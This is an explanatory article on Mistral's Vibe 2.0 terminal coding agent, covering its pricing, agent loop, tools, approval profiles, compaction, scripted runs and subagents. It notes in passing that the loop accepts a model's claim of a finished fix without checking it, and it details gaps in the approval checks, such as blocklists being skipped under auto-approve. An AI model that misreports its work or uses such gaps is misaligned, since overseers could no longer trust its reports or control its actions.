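# Mistral Vibe 2.0, a Terminal Coding Agent

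## What Mistral launched in January 2026

Mistral Vibe is a coding agent, a program in which a language model reads and edits files and runs commands in repeated steps to finish a software task. Developers use it in a terminal, a text window for controlling a computer by typing commands. The French company Mistral AI released version 2.0 on 27 January 2026, making the product generally available and moving it from free testing to paid subscription plans. The company's announcement, "Terminally online Mistral Vibe", has the same date in its news feed.

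Timothée Lacroix, a cofounder of Mistral, told VentureBeat that the announcement was "more of an upgrade and general availability", meaning that the company considered the product finished enough to sell and support. A first version had come out seven weeks earlier, when, he said, "everything was free and in testing". VentureBeat's article, *A European AI challenger goes after GitHub Copilot*, describes the launch in grander terms, as a significant upgrade and the company's most aggressive push yet into AI-assisted programming.

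Lacroix's wording fits the product better. Mistral's *Introducing* (2025), the post on the first release, shows that the December version could already edit files, search code, work with version control and run commands. Version 2.0 added custom subagents (helper agents for narrow jobs such as writing tests), multiple-choice questions for ambiguous instructions, and slash commands that start a workflow the user has prepared. In two smaller changes, users could now combine tools and permissions into their own modes, and the program began updating continuously through the command line. These are additions to a working tool, and the larger change in January was commercial.

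The coding agent now came with two paid plans for Le Chat, Mistral's chat assistant: Le Chat Pro, at $14.99 a month, and Le Chat Team, at $24.99 per seat. Subscribers could pay for further use beyond their plan's allowance. On the same day, according to Mistral's *Changelog*, the company began charging for use of Devstral 2, the model behind the agent, through its API, which lets other programs call the model over the internet. Developers could still try the model for free through the company's "Experiment" plan, according to The Decoder's *Mistral AI launches terminal-based coding agent Vibe 2.0*.

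However, the charge applied to Mistral's hosted service, not to the program on the user's machine. Mistral had published the terminal agent's source code in December under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute it. Devstral 2 was the default model, but users could substitute a custom one, according to Mistral's *Quickstart*, a guide from the Devstral 2 period. In October 2026, for its *Mistral Vibe CLI review*, Brethof AI connected a later version to a model through its own server, and the program opened straight into the chat without a Mistral account or a key.

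### One request, step by step

Suppose a developer's project fails one automated test, a short piece of code that runs part of the program and checks the result. The developer opens a terminal in the project's folder, types `vibe`, and asks the agent to find the failing test and fix the cause.

Vibe combines a language model with a harness. The language model, which in January 2026 was Devstral 2, is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to produce a likely continuation of whatever text it receives. It only takes in and puts out text, so it cannot open a file or start a test by itself. The harness, Vibe CLI (command-line interface), is the software around the model that gives it tools for such actions, along with instructions, memory and limits. Either can change without the other, and both changed during 2026.

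The harness first assembles a text for the model containing the developer's request, standing instructions, a list of tools and a few facts about the project. These facts include its file structure and its status in Git, the program most developers use to record versions of their code. The model replies with a request to run the project's tests. Such a command can do damage, so the harness shows it to the developer and waits for approval. It then runs the command and adds the output to the text, including the name of the failing test and the error message.

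The model now continues from a longer text, and may next ask to search the code for the function named in the error message. The harness runs the search and adds the result. In the next round, the harness opens the file, which shows, for example, that the function rounds a price down instead of to the nearest cent. The model proposes an edit, the harness writes it to the disk, and the tests run again. If they pass, the model writes a short summary of the repair and stops. If they fail, the loop continues with the new error message.

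What the developer must approve depends on the settings and the version. Mistral's *Vibe Code*, a documentation page from after Mistral renamed the product, describes an agent that asks before running shell commands (those typed in a terminal) but edits files without asking, unless the user picks a stricter setting. The user can interrupt it at any step.

Models process text as tokens, which are often pieces of words. "Rounding", for example, might become "round" and "ing". Providers bill for the tokens a model reads as well as those it writes. In the example, the repair changes only one line, but the model has to process the request, the test output, the search results and the open file again on each round, so most of the tokens are ones it reads.

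Devstral 2 can take into account at most 256,000 tokens of text at once, a limit called its context window. This is ample for one failing test and a handful of source files but too small for a large company's entire codebase. That is one reason the agent searches for the relevant function instead of reading the whole project. A test run that prints thousands of lines can use up much of the window before the model has seen any code.

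The last term is open weights. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers set during training that determine its output; Devstral 2 has 123 billion of them. Mistral lets anyone download and run them, subject to a licence. The developer in the example could therefore run the model on their own machine and have the test repaired without sending any code to Mistral. But Mistral says Devstral 2 needs at least four H100-class processors, which are data-centre equipment. Devstral Small 2 has 24 billion parameters and runs on consumer machines; Lacroix recommended it for "working on the train".

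Mistral calls both the harness and the models "open-source", but it provides source code for the harness and weights for the models. Programmers can read Vibe CLI's source code line by line to find out what the program does. They can run the weights and train them further, but nobody can tell by reading these numbers how the model will respond to a failing test.

### Mistral and the agents it joined

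Mistral, a Paris company founded in 2023, began by publishing open-weight models and opened Le Chat to the public in February 2024. By the time of Vibe 2.0 it was Europe's leading developer of language models, though still far smaller than its American competitors. A funding round in September 2025 had valued it at €11.7 billion. A few days before the launch, its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told Bloomberg Television that he expected revenue to pass €1 billion by the end of 2026. After the launch, Mistral announced a further round of €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion. It aimed Vibe 2.0 mainly at large organisations with old, private code, which they hesitate to send to a third party.

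Vibe entered the market after several similar agents. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison went through its source code on 9 December 2025, the day of the first release. Willison (2025), in *mistralai/mistral-vibe*, called the agent a neat implementation of the "now standard terminal coding agent pattern". Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI already followed that pattern, as did the less familiar OpenHands and Kimi CLI. Most of the differences Willison listed are in how the agents were built. Mistral wrote Vibe in Python, while OpenAI used Rust for Codex CLI and Google used TypeScript for Gemini CLI. Willison also found Vibe's code pleasant to read, with the most important instructions to the model in separate text files.

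Of the three large American agents, only Claude Code was closed source, so an open harness alone did not distinguish Vibe. Fewer companies offered both an open harness and their own open-weight model, though the Chinese firm Moonshot AI also did so with Kimi CLI and Kimi K2.

### From Devstral to the desktop app

Vibe has changed so quickly that a description of the January product may not fit the one Mistral sold in December. Most of the dates below come from Mistral's changelog, but two need other evidence.

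The first is version 3 of Vibe CLI, which appeared between 9 September and 21 October 2026. A release log, *pypi mistral-vibe 2.25.1* (2026), shows that Mistral was still on version 2 on 9 September, and Brethof AI's testers had version 3.0.1 by 21 October. The other is the desktop app, which Cornelißen (2026) reported in *Mistral Vibe gibt es jetzt als Desktop-App* on 19 November, one day after the German edition of The Decoder did.

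| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 May 2025 | Mistral releases Devstral Small, the first Devstral model |
| 9 December 2025 | Devstral 2 and the first Vibe CLI come out, free during testing |
| 27 January 2026 | Vibe 2.0 becomes generally available, and Devstral 2 moves to paid API access |
| 28 April 2026 | Mistral releases Mistral Medium 3.5, which replaces Devstral 2 in Vibe at the end of the month |
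| 28 May 2026 | Le Chat takes the name Vibe |
| 9 September to 21 October 2026 | Version 3 of Vibe CLI appears |
| 6 October 2026 | Mistral Large 4 enters public preview |
| By 18 November 2026 | Mistral releases a desktop app for macOS and Windows |

The change of model matters most for anyone evaluating the agent. Devstral 2 was Vibe's default model for only about three months after the January launch, so tests from February and June are tests of different models. By early December 2026, the picture of the interface on Mistral's product page showed Mistral Large 4 as the model. It is much larger, with 1 trillion parameters, of which Mistral says 49 billion are active, whereas Devstral 2 is a dense model, which uses all of its parameters for every token.

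Mistral also rebuilt parts of the harness. Willison had found that the interface was built with Python libraries, but by November 2026 Mistral described it as a separate Rust program bundled with the package.

Some later additions addressed points Lacroix had made in January. He told VentureBeat that coding agents did not yet feel like having a team of developers, because there was no natural way to leave several tasks running on the same code and return to them. In May, Mistral introduced web coding sessions that run in parallel on its servers and continue while the user's computer is off. The November desktop app gives each task its own working copy of the project, so that two fixes do not overwrite each other. Lacroix had also said he was most excited about using such agents outside programming, and the other half of the May release was for that kind of work.

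### The change of name

Until 28 May 2026, "Vibe" meant only the coding agent. That day, Mistral's *Vibe gets to work* (2026) announced that "Le Chat is now Vibe". The name has since covered a general assistant with several modes. Work mode searches a company's documents, goes through mail and calendars, and drafts reports. Code mode includes the terminal agent, an extension for the code editor VS Code, and the new web sessions. Chat mode kept the old Le Chat for the time being, though Mistral said it would soon retire it.

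Existing customers kept their plans, settings and history, so the plan called "Le Chat Pro" in January reports is the same one called "Pro" in later reports, at the same monthly price. Mistral also redirected old documentation links to new pages, so a link from January may now lead to a description of a later product.

The new name makes reports from the second half of 2026 harder to interpret. An article on "Vibe" may not be about programming, and one that is may be about the web version. For example, heise online's *Mistral Vibe*, a test of the renamed service, reported that Vibe Code was not yet publicly available. This can only refer to the web version, since the terminal agent had been on general release since January.

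Mistral's May post can also mislead readers about dates. Its "Updates to Vibe CLI" section lists custom subagents, multiple-choice questions and skills that work as slash commands, but VentureBeat had described all three in January. Another listed item, `/teleport`, does not appear in the January reports. This command moves a live session between the terminal and Mistral's servers.

"Vibe CLI" remains the unambiguous name for the terminal agent. The VS Code extension runs on the same harness, so much of what is true of the CLI also applies to the extension. The desktop app shares the CLI's agent engine and session logs, but Cornelißen reports that Mistral warns its tools and instructions to the model can differ from the CLI's.

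## How the agent works through a task

Vibe CLI's source code is public, so outsiders can trace how the program handles a request. CodeDocs Vault's *Agent Conversation Loop* does this for version 2.0.2, released within days of the January launch, and links each step to a file in the code. wordslab-org's *Mistral vibe 2.0* covers the tools in more detail but is less reliable. It contradicts itself on one important point, and phrases such as "I've completed an in-depth exploration" suggest that an AI assistant wrote much of it. It is the only source for the January size and time limits given below. Cepl (2026), in *File python-mistral-vibe.changes of Package python-mistral-vibe*, lists the changes in each release up to 2.0.2 for users of openSUSE, a version of Linux, which helps date some of the features.

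### What the model receives first

The harness opens every conversation with a system prompt, a text that the model rereads on each round. In January this text began with general instructions on tone, using tools and changing code. The harness then added the name of the operating system, advice on each tool, and short descriptions of any skills (written instructions for recurring jobs) and subagents. The prompt ended with the project's directory tree, Git status, five latest commits and README file.

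By default, the directory tree went three levels deep and stopped at 1,000 files or 40,000 characters, and the harness loaded at most 32 kilobytes of the README. The harness collected all this at the start of the conversation and didn't update it, so the model had to rely on later messages to keep track of files the agent created afterward.

Mistral has since shortened this opening text. In its mid-2026 README, Mistral still described a scan of the project's file structure. In the README for version 3.0.4, from 30 October, Mistral lists only the project's location, Git branch and recent commits. This leaves more room for the task, but the model now has to search for files that the scan would have shown it.

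The system prompt includes prose advice on using tools, such as searching with the `grep` tool instead of a shell command. Alongside the conversation, the harness also sends the model a schema for each tool, a machine-readable description of its name, purpose and arguments. The schema for reading a file, for example, requires a path and allows a starting line and a maximum number of lines. The harness rejects calls that do not fit the schema, but it does not enforce the advice.

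### The loop

CodeDocs Vault describes a loop that, slightly simplified, runs as follows:

1. The harness adds the user's message to the conversation.
2. It checks the limits on turns, cost and length, and may stop the run or shorten the conversation.
3. It sends the whole conversation to the model, which replies with text, one or more tool calls, or both.
4. It checks that each call names an existing tool and has valid arguments. If a call fails this check, the harness adds an error message to the conversation for the model to read.
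5. It checks the permission for each valid call, asks the user if necessary, runs the tool and adds the result.
6. It goes back to step 2, unless the model's reply contained no tool call.

A run therefore normally ends when the model replies with text alone. It can also end when it reaches a limit or the user interrupts it. The harness does not check that the work is done in any of these cases, so the loop ends the same way whether the model has fixed a bug or wrongly reports that it has. The advice for the to-do list is never to mark a task as complete while tests are failing, but in January the loop did not enforce this.

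Users of version 3 can enforce testing with a hook, a command they supply that the harness runs at a fixed point. According to Mistral, a hook can run the project's tests each time the model stops and send any failure back to it as a new message. The harness allows three retries per turn, then accepts the answer even if the tests still fail. In mid-2026, hooks were still experimental and users had to switch them on.

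The model can make several tool calls in one reply, for example to read three files. Version 2.0.2 ran such calls one after another. llm-coding's *Vibe*, a mid-2026 third-party study of the code, describes a later version that runs them at the same time. The calls may then finish out of order, and the model could mistake one file's contents for another's. NewReleases' *pypi mistral-vibe 2.3.0* lists a fix for a fault of this kind, after which the harness returned results in the order of the calls.

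According to llm-coding, if the user presses Escape while a command is running, the harness cancels the command and records the cancellation as its result. The model can then see in the next round that the command did not finish.

### The tools and their limits

Version 2.0 had six tools for ordinary work, with these default limits according to wordslab-org:

| Tool | Use | Default limits |
|---|---|---|
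| `read_file` | Reads a text file or a range of its lines | 64,000 bytes per call |
| `write_file` | Creates a file or replaces a whole one | 64,000 bytes per call; replaces an existing file only if the call says so explicitly |
| `search_replace` | Changes passages within a file | 100,000 bytes of search and replacement text |
| `bash` | Runs a shell command | 300 seconds; 16,000 bytes of output |
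| `grep` | Searches files for a pattern | 60 seconds; 100 matches; 64,000 bytes of output |
| `todo` | Keeps a list of tasks | 100 tasks |

Two further tools put questions to the user and hand work to subagents.

The size limits keep tool results from filling the context window. At roughly four bytes per token, a full read of 64,000 bytes takes up 16,000 tokens, or a sixteenth of Devstral 2's window. If a file is longer, the harness returns the first part with a note that it is incomplete, and the model can then read the next lines. Truncated `grep` results also include a note, but truncated `bash` results do not, at least in wordslab-org's listing, so the model may not notice that part of a long test log is missing.

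If a shell command runs for more than 300 seconds, the harness kills it and any processes it has started. Many projects have test suites that take longer than this, so the model can request more time in the call, and the tool's instructions encourage it to do so. The harness also sets several variables that indicate to programs that no person is present, because a command might otherwise wait for a key press until the time ran out.

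In version 2.0, a change of folder in one shell command probably doesn't carry over to the next, so the model would have to change folder and run the tests in a single command. According to that version's instructions to the model, as wordslab-org reproduces them, the shell tool is stateless and each command starts in a fresh environment. Mistral itself later wrote of the "legacy one-shot `bash` tool". However, its mid-2026 README called the shell a "stateful terminal", which would mean that a change of folder does carry over.

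Version 3 has a stateful alternative that lets the agent leave a server running in the background, read its output later and type into it. Mistral is testing this with some users, chosen through its own servers, although a setting in the program also affects which shell tools appear. Two people with the same version may therefore have different tools, and the published code alone does not show which ones a particular person has.

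### Why an edit must match one place

To change part of a file with `search_replace`, the model sends the passage to replace and the new text, and the harness finds the passage and swaps it. Rewriting the whole file would use more tokens and might change other lines by accident, so Mistral instructs the model to prefer `search_replace` for existing files.

The call contains no line number, so the place is identified by the passage, which must match the file exactly, including spaces and indentation. If the passage is not in the file, the model has probably reproduced the text incorrectly or the file has changed since it was read. The harness then returns the closest passage it can find and the differences. If the passage occurs twice, the harness cannot determine which occurrence to use.

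wordslab-org gives contradictory accounts of what happens if the passage appears more than once. According to the tool's instructions, which wordslab-org quotes in full, the tool returns an error, but wordslab-org's own summary of the code lists a warning. After an error, the file would be unchanged and the model could try again with a longer passage. A warning might come only after the harness had edited the wrong place. In either case, the model can avoid the problem by including enough surrounding lines to make the passage unique.

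The tool still works on the same principle, but its name is now `edit`.

### From a failing test to a tested fix

The example from the previous section, in which a function rounds a price down instead of to the nearest cent, shows what these rules mean in practice. Suppose that the file `prices.py` contains two short functions:

```python
def to_cents(price):
    return int(price * 100)

def loyalty_points(price):
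    return int(price * 100)
```

In Python, `int` drops everything after the decimal point. Computers store most decimal fractions only approximately, so 19.99 times 100 comes out slightly below 1,999, and `to_cents` returns 1998. The shop rounds loyalty points down on purpose, so the second function is correct. In January the run could have gone like this:

| Round | The model's call | What the harness adds to the context |
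|---|---|---|
| 1 | `bash`: run `pytest`, a common test program | An error with the test output: `to_cents(19.99)` gave 1998, but the test expected 1999 |
| 2 | `grep`: search for `def to_cents` | One match, in `prices.py` |
| 3 | `read_file`: open `prices.py` | The text of both functions |
| 4 | `search_replace`: in `to_cents`, replace `int` with `round` | A report that one passage and one line have changed |
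| 5 | `bash`: run `pytest` again | The test output, now without failures |
| 6 | None; the model writes a summary | The summary, after which the loop ends |

In round 4, the model can't use `return int(price * 100)` alone as the search text because the line occurs twice. It has to include the line above, `def to_cents(price):`, to make the passage unique. A careless edit might also have changed the loyalty points function, and the tests would have caught the mistake only if one of them covered it.

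The first test run reaches the model as an error because version 2.0 treats a non-zero exit code as a failed tool call, and `pytest`, like most test programs, returns one when a test fails. Version 3 counts such a command as successful and leaves the model to interpret the exit code. This makes sense for a coding agent, which is often looking for failing tests.

The harness also adds each of the model's calls to the conversation and removes nothing during the task. At the end, the context still contains the old text of `prices.py` from round 3, and only the later edit shows the model that this copy is out of date.

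### Permissions and profiles

In the example, the developer would have had to approve three of the five calls. According to Mistral's guide from the Devstral 2 period, Vibe showed a full preview and asked for confirmation before editing files or running commands. Each tool has one of three permission levels. With "always", the harness runs the tool without asking; with "ask", it waits for the user's approval; with "never", it blocks the tool.

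For some tools the decision also depends on the content of the call. A user can list shell commands that the harness should always run or always refuse. In January the commands permitted by default included `echo`, `find` and `git`, and those refused included text editors and debuggers, which would wait for someone to type. The harness compares only the beginning of a command with these lists, so an entry for `git status` also covers `git status --short`.

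In version 2.0.2, the harness first checked whether the user had switched on automatic approval, and if so ran the tool at once. Otherwise it checked the lists and then the tool's own permission level, and finally asked the user. So by CodeDocs Vault's account, a list of forbidden commands gave no protection at this stage once automatic approval was on.

If the user refuses a call, the harness adds the refusal to the conversation and the run continues. The model can then propose something else or explain why it needs the command. In the mid-2026 code, an approval could also cover similar calls for the rest of the session. The current approval prompt lets the user approve a call once, for the session, or permanently.

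Vibe groups permissions into agent profiles so that users don't have to set each tool's permissions by hand. Until January these profiles were "modes"; Cepl lists their conversion into agents among the changes in version 2.0.0. A profile can also set the model, the system prompt and the available tools. For instance, a team could write a reviewer profile that can read and search but not edit files or run commands. Users switch between profiles with Shift+Tab.

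The built-in profiles have changed since the launch. The right-hand column of the table follows the *Safety, approvals, and permissions* page of Mistral's current documentation.

| Profile | January 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| `default` | Asks before running tools; used unless the user chooses another | Replaced by `ask`, which the user has to select |
| `plan` | Only reads and plans | No longer among the listed built-in profiles |
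| `accept-edits` | Edits files without asking | The same, and now used unless the user chooses another |
| `auto-approve` | Runs everything without asking | The same, but an administrator can disable it |
| `smart-approve` | Did not exist | A model decides which calls need approval |

Mistral changed the default approval profile at some point between mid-2026 and October, so earlier and later descriptions of the product differ. The mid-2026 README describes a default profile that requires approval for tools. Brethof AI tested version 3.0.1 in October and found that, under the default profile, the agent wrote file edits without asking but needed approval for shell commands, except read-only ones such as `ls`. Mistral's README for version 3.0.4 confirms the new default. After an update, a developer who had never chosen a profile may have found that the agent no longer waited for approval before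 writing edits to disk.

In the mid-2026 code, llm-coding found that a separate part of the harness enforced the plan profile's read-only rule, so the profile did not rely only on telling the model not to edit. Mistral's documentation still recommends "a plan agent" for unfamiliar code, although its table of built-in profiles doesn't list one.

With `smart-approve`, the harness first applies the user's own lists and reuses earlier approvals from the session. A model then classifies each remaining call based on the user's request and the call's arguments. If the model classifies the call as safe, the harness runs it and shows a note with the reason. Otherwise, the harness sends the reason back to the agent, which can try something less risky, and prompts the user if the agent persists. Each classification requires an additional model call, by default to a small, fast Mistral model where one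 is available. Mistral warns that the classifier is not a sandbox (a closed environment that limits the damage a program can do). A call wrongly classified as safe runs with all of the user's access rights.

In version 2.0, Vibe's tools for reading and editing files rejected paths outside the project folder, according to wordslab-org's account. Today the harness requires the user's approval for such paths, even if the tool is set to "always", unless the user has turned on automatic approval for everything or permitted that path. Users can also set it to reject these paths. For shell commands, the harness checks only the paths that appear in the command itself, so a script that builds a path while running can still reach folders outside the project.

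### Shortening a long conversation

The conversation in the example is short, but a large refactoring can take hundreds of calls, and each one makes the conversation longer. The harness compacts the conversation before it fills the context window.

To compact a conversation, the harness in version 2.0.2 saved it to a log and prompted the model to summarize it in seven sections. The harness then replaced everything except the system prompt with that summary. Mistral had raised the "context length" from 100,000 to 200,000 tokens in version 1.1.0, according to Cepl. Compaction probably started at 200,000 tokens, which would have left about 56,000 tokens of Devstral 2's window for the summary and other output.

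Anything the summary omits is gone from the model's context. The model no longer has the exact text of the files it read, which it needs for an edit, so it usually has to read a file again before changing it. An early instruction, such as not to touch a certain folder, survives only if the model includes it in the summary.

In version 3, Mistral sets the default threshold by a formula:

threshold = min(256,000, context window − 60,000)

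By default, compaction starts at 202,144 tokens for a model with a 262,144-token window and at 256,000 for a model with a million-token window, so a larger window delays it only up to a limit. If the first request for a summary fails, the harness sends a second one with a plain transcript of the conversation, no tools, and as little reasoning as the model allows.

The mid-2026 version started a new session after each compaction and linked it to the old one. Compaction now keeps the same session and leaves the visible conversation unchanged, so a developer can scroll back to messages that the model no longer has in full.

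### Runs without a user

Developers can also start Vibe from a script with `vibe --prompt` and a task, for example to examine every failed build overnight. The agent then works through the same loop without opening a chat. It can return its output as plain text or as JSON, which other programs can read.

Nobody is present to approve tool calls during a scripted run. In January, Vibe approved every call in these runs by default, according to Mistral's guide from that period. NewReleases' *pypi mistral-vibe 2.11.1* lists the removal of this default. Scripted runs now use the same default profile as interactive ones, and the harness denies every call that would need approval.

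The same command can therefore have a different result today. In January, `vibe --prompt "Fix the failing test"` could complete all six rounds of the example. In version 3, the agent can still edit `prices.py`, because the default profile permits edits, but it cannot run `pytest` to find the fault or check the repair. The developer has to add `pytest` to the permitted commands or approve everything with `--auto-approve`, which Mistral recommends only inside a sandbox.

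In January, Vibe had two options for limiting scripted runs. The first, `--max-turns`, stops a run after a given number of replies from the model. A tight limit can leave the project changed but untested. With a limit of four, the run in the example would end after the edit but before the test that checks it.

The second option, `--max-price`, sets a maximum cost in dollars. The harness counts the tokens and multiplies them by the model's prices:

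cost = (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) ÷ 1,000,000

where both prices are per million tokens. The input adds up quickly, since each round includes the whole conversation so far. Suppose that the opening text takes up 8,000 tokens and each round adds 1,000. The six rounds of the example then use 8,000 + 9,000 + 10,000 + 11,000 + 12,000 + 13,000 = 63,000 input tokens, though the conversation never contains more than about 14,000.

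In version 2.0.2, the harness checked the price limit between rounds, so the last round could take the cost somewhat over the limit. The harness calculates the cost from the prices in the model's settings, so for a custom model with no prices set, the cost would stay at zero and the limit would never apply.

Mistral later added limits on total tokens and running time. Version 3 also returns an exit code to the calling script, showing how the run ended: 0 if the agent finished, 2 if the model service or the program failed, and 3 if, for example, the run reached a limit. A 0 means only that the model stopped on its own, so the script has to run the tests itself to check whether the repair works.

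### Working inside an editor

Vibe's package includes a second program, `vibe-acp`, for developers who prefer to stay in their code editor. It uses the Agent Client Protocol (ACP), a common set of messages between coding agents and editors. Version 2.0.0 moved to a newer release of the `agent-client-protocol` package. An editor that supports the protocol can work with Vibe without Vibe-specific code. By mid-January 2026, Mistral had published instructions for Zed, Neovim and the JetBrains editors.

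The editor starts `vibe-acp` in the background and exchanges messages with it over standard input and output. The agent runs the same loop as in the terminal, but some of the tools differ. As llm-coding describes, the agent passes file and terminal operations to the editor, which carries them out.

These separate tools have had their own bugs. Cepl lists a fix in version 1.3.5 for the editor program's failure to find the shell tool, and another in 2.0.2 for chained commands, which put several commands on one line, such as changing folder and then running the tests. Before the 2.0.2 fix, the tool did not pass on the whole line, so a developer using Vibe in an editor in the first days after the launch could have seen a test command fail even though it worked in the terminal.

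## Subagents, clarifying questions and slash commands

The three main additions in Vibe 2.0 are subagents, clarifying questions and slash commands. Subagents and clarifying questions are tools that the model calls as it would `grep` or `bash`, while slash commands are for the user. openSUSE's *python-mistral-vibe.changes* (2026), the release log that Cepl keeps, lists all three as new in version 2.0.0.

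The "unified agent modes" in 2.0 were a revision of the modes in version 1.2.0, although Mistral's launch announcement, which Releasebot's *Mistral Release Notes* (2026) reproduces, gives them as much space as the other features. Vibe had also supported skills since version 1.3.0, and 2.0 let users call them as slash commands. Both earlier versions were out by 14 January.

### How a subagent works

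Suppose the developer from the earlier example has repaired `to_cents` and now asks whether any other code in the shop rounds prices wrongly. The main agent could read all the relevant files itself, or it could hand the search to a subagent with the `task` tool:

```python
task(
    task="Find every function that converts a price to cents. "
         "List the file, the function and how it rounds.",
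    agent="explore"
)
```

According to wordslab-org's description of the 2.0 code, these are the tool's only two arguments. If the model doesn't name an agent, the harness uses `explore`. The harness checks that the named profile exists and is a subagent, so the model can't use the tool to start an ordinary profile such as `auto-approve`. By default, it also asks the user to approve the delegation. It then starts a second copy of the agent loop with its own settings and conversation. When that loop ends, the main agent receives the subagent's text, the number of turns it took, and a note on whether it finished.

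The call passes only the task text from the main conversation to the subagent, so that text has to make sense by itself. Given "Check the other function too", the subagent couldn't tell which function was meant. The main agent sees the subagent's report but not the files behind it, so it can't notice that the subagent overlooked a function unless it searches again.

In January the user could not easily check the subagent's work afterwards either, because the harness did not log subagents' sessions. Version 2.3.0, released on 27 February, began saving them in a subfolder of the main session, according to NewReleases.

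Vibe's built-in subagent was `explore`, which Mistral described in mid-2026 as read-only and meant for exploring a codebase. It could report the location of a faulty function to the main agent, but the main agent still had to open the file before editing it, because an edit had to match the existing text exactly.

### Why delegation saves context

Suppose the relevant files contain 60,000 tokens and the subagent's report contains 1,000. If the main agent reads the files itself, they take up almost a quarter of Devstral 2's context window and stay there until the harness compacts the conversation. If the subagent reads them instead, the main conversation grows by little more than the report's 1,000 tokens.

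Because a shorter conversation makes every later round smaller, delegation can also reduce the total number of tokens. Suppose that the main conversation already contains 40,000 tokens, that the subagent starts with 8,000, and that either agent would read the files in six calls of 10,000 tokens each. Afterwards the main agent works for another 20 rounds. Leaving out the text that the models write and anything the later rounds add, the input tokens come to:

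| | Main agent reads the files | Subagent reads the files |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the files | 390,000 | 306,000 |
| The next 20 rounds | 2,000,000 | 820,000 |
| Total | 2,390,000 | 1,126,000 |

The first figure is the sum of six rounds that start at 40,000 tokens and grow by 10,000 each time. With delegation, the main agent needs one round of 40,000 tokens to call the subagent. The subagent then needs seven rounds, which grow from 8,000 to 68,000 tokens and total 266,000. Most of the saving comes later, when each of the main agent's rounds contains 41,000 tokens instead of 100,000.

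In a fresh session with only this one question, delegation would use slightly more input tokens. The main agent could read the files and answer with 266,000. With a subagent, the total would be 283,000, because the subagent would do the same reading and the main agent would need two rounds of its own.

Delegating work to subagents probably saved no time in January, when tool calls still ran one after another and the main agent had to wait for each subagent to finish. By mid-2026, Mistral's README described subagents as a way to do "parallel work".

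### Defining a subagent

Users can write their own subagents as small configuration files. A team that often checks how its code handles money might save this one as `money.toml`:

```toml
# ~/.vibe/agents/money.toml
agent_type = "subagent"
display_name = "Money"
description = "Finds code that converts or rounds prices."
enabled_tools = ["read_file", "grep"]
```

The second line makes the profile a subagent, and the last limits it to reading and searching. The description matters because the main agent relies on it to decide when to use the subagent. A file in `~/.vibe/agents/` applies to all of a user's projects, while one in a project's `.vibe/agents/` folder applies only to that project.

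In January Mistral suggested subagents for deployment scripts, reviews and test generation, and wrote that users could "invoke them on demand". Users can do this only indirectly. According to *Agents*, a page of Mistral's current documentation, they can't select a subagent themselves. They can ask the main agent to use one, but the model has to invoke it.

The same page describes several rules for the version on sale in December. A subagent returns only text and can't ask the user anything. A custom subagent can use only the built-in tools that its file allows, not tools from outside servers or plugins, and its permissions can never be broader than the main agent's. It can run on a different model than the rest of the session, which would let a cheaper model do the reading. Up to 32 subagents can run at once by default. If the main agent starts another, the harness closes the one that has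 been waiting longest.

Mistral no longer mentions `explore` there. Without a custom subagent, the main agent now starts a generic one that has the same tools and follows the main agent's instructions. The default subagent can therefore edit files if the session permits it, whereas the January default could only read them. A developer who wants the old restriction has to define a read-only subagent like the one above, or switch subagents off with `enable_subagents = false`.

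Mistral also let the main agent and its subagents share more during the year. NewReleases' *pypi mistral-vibe 2.9.0* lists a shared folder for temporary files, which gives them a way to exchange information besides the subagent's report. NewReleases' *pypi mistral-vibe 2.10.0* lists a fix that shares the session's permissions with subagents. Before that, a user who had approved a command for the whole session may have had to approve it again before a subagent could run it.

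### Clarifying questions

Suppose the developer writes "make the rounding consistent". In the example project, this could mean a change to `to_cents` alone or to the loyalty points function as well. With the `ask_user_question` tool, the model can find out before it edits anything:

```python
ask_user_question(questions=[{
    "question": "Should loyalty points round to the nearest point too?",
    "header": "Points",
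    "options": [
        {"label": "Keep rounding down",
         "description": "Change only to_cents"},
        {"label": "Round to nearest",
         "description": "Change both functions"}
    ]
}])
```

The terminal shows the options as a menu, and the harness returns the user's choice to the model as the result of the call. A call can contain one to four questions, which appear as tabs, and each question has two to four options. The harness adds an "Other" option for a free-text answer. The model can let the user select several options, for example when the question is which features to include. The user can cancel the call instead of answering. The tool doesn't need approval because it changes nothing on the machine.

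In 2.0 the harness rejected calls with too many questions or options, or with a header of more than 12 characters. Only the tool's instructions to the model covered when to ask a question. wordslab-org reproduces these instructions but mistakenly prints them under the `task` tool. They tell the model "Don't hesitate to use this tool" and explain that asking is better than guessing wrong. They suggest asking about unclear requirements, choices between libraries or designs, and matters of taste such as naming, and to check the model's understanding before a large piece of work, among other occasions. They also tell the model to ask early and to put its recommended option first, marked as recommended.

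These instructions are advice, like the rest of the system prompt. The loop has no step that detects an ambiguous request, so if the model takes "make the rounding consistent" to mean both functions, it can change both without asking. Vibe can ask, and Mistral encourages the model to do so, but Mistral promised more in its announcement, which said "Vibe asks before it acts." The 2.0 tool also set no limit on the number of calls, so a model that followed the advice too eagerly could interrupt the user repeatedly.

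The tool for asking clarifying questions works only in an interactive session, because the interface supplies the function that shows the question and collects the answer. A scripted run with `vibe --prompt` lacks that function, so the call fails and the model has to choose an interpretation or give up. Subagents can't ask questions either, so the main agent has to resolve any ambiguity with the user before it delegates a task.

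The classifier in the `smart-approve` profile at first checked clarifying questions too, so it could block a question or show the user a dialog requesting permission to ask one. Mistral fixed this on 9 September, according to *pypi mistral-vibe 2.25.1*, and questions under that profile have since gone straight to the user.

### Slash commands from skills

A skill is a folder that contains a file called `SKILL.md`. The file begins with metadata between two lines of dashes, followed by instructions in ordinary language. A skill for preparing a release could look like this:

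```markdown
---
name: release-check
description: Checks whether the project is ready for release.
user-invocable: true
---

Run the full test suite. If a test fails, stop and report it.
Compare the version number with the latest Git tag.
List all changes since that tag in plain language.
```

The line `user-invocable: true` turns the skill into a slash command. When the user types `/release-check`, which the program also offers as an autocompletion, the agent loads the instructions. Mistral's explanation uses an equals sign for this setting, but the metadata is in YAML, which needs the colon shown in Mistral's example.

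The system prompt initially includes only a short description of each skill, so a team can keep dozens of skills without filling the context window with instructions irrelevant to the current task.

The model chooses whether to start a subagent or ask a question, and it can choose to load a skill whose description fits the task. A slash command lets the user load a skill without relying on the model to recognize when it's needed. The model still has to carry out the skill's instructions, and it may skip or misread a step. If some steps must never vary, a team could put them in a shell script, which runs the same commands every time, and have the skill tell the agent to run it.

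In its mid-2026 README, Mistral lists several places where Vibe looks for skills:

| Location | Scope |
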